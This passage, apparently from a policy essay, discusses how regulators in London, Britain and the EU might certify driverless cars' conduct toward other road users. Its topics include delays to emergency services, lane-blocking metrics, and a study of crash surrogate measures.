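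Several organisations and writers want the authorities to consider these effects. Consumer Reports supports the draft regulation's provisions on traffic disruption and wants state and local officials, who deal with how the cars behave around emergency crews and schools, to keep their powers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion, road danger and the emergency services among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, welcomes the committee's call for more local accountability. He describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane street, apparently unable to tell whether a car that was parking was in its way. London's test cars still have safety drivers.

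Some of these effects are safety problems even on a narrow definition. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient may die, and crash statistics will not include the death. Hard braking can injure the driver behind. A developer who omits such events from the safety case because the checker worked correctly has defined safety too narrowly.

The market argument is much more convincing for passengers' comfort. The British draft divides the subject in roughly this way, including consideration for other road users but leaving out passenger wellbeing. However, the Department for Transport left it out because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system are a better place to deal with it, not because it expects customers to do so.

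Certifying conduct towards other people would not require a proof. A developer could add a claim to the safety case that the car does not unreasonably obstruct or alarm others. The evidence might include examiners' reports, how many minutes the car blocked a lane per thousand miles, and complaints from people outside the car.

The safety measures that regulators are considering would provide only part of this. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 88 per cent, and the time to a collision with an AUC of 83 per cent. A developer could use these measures to identify a planner that drives too close to the limit before anyone is hurt. But they are not designed to detect a car that waits too long, so the developer would have to measure delays separately,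 and again after every significant change to the planner.
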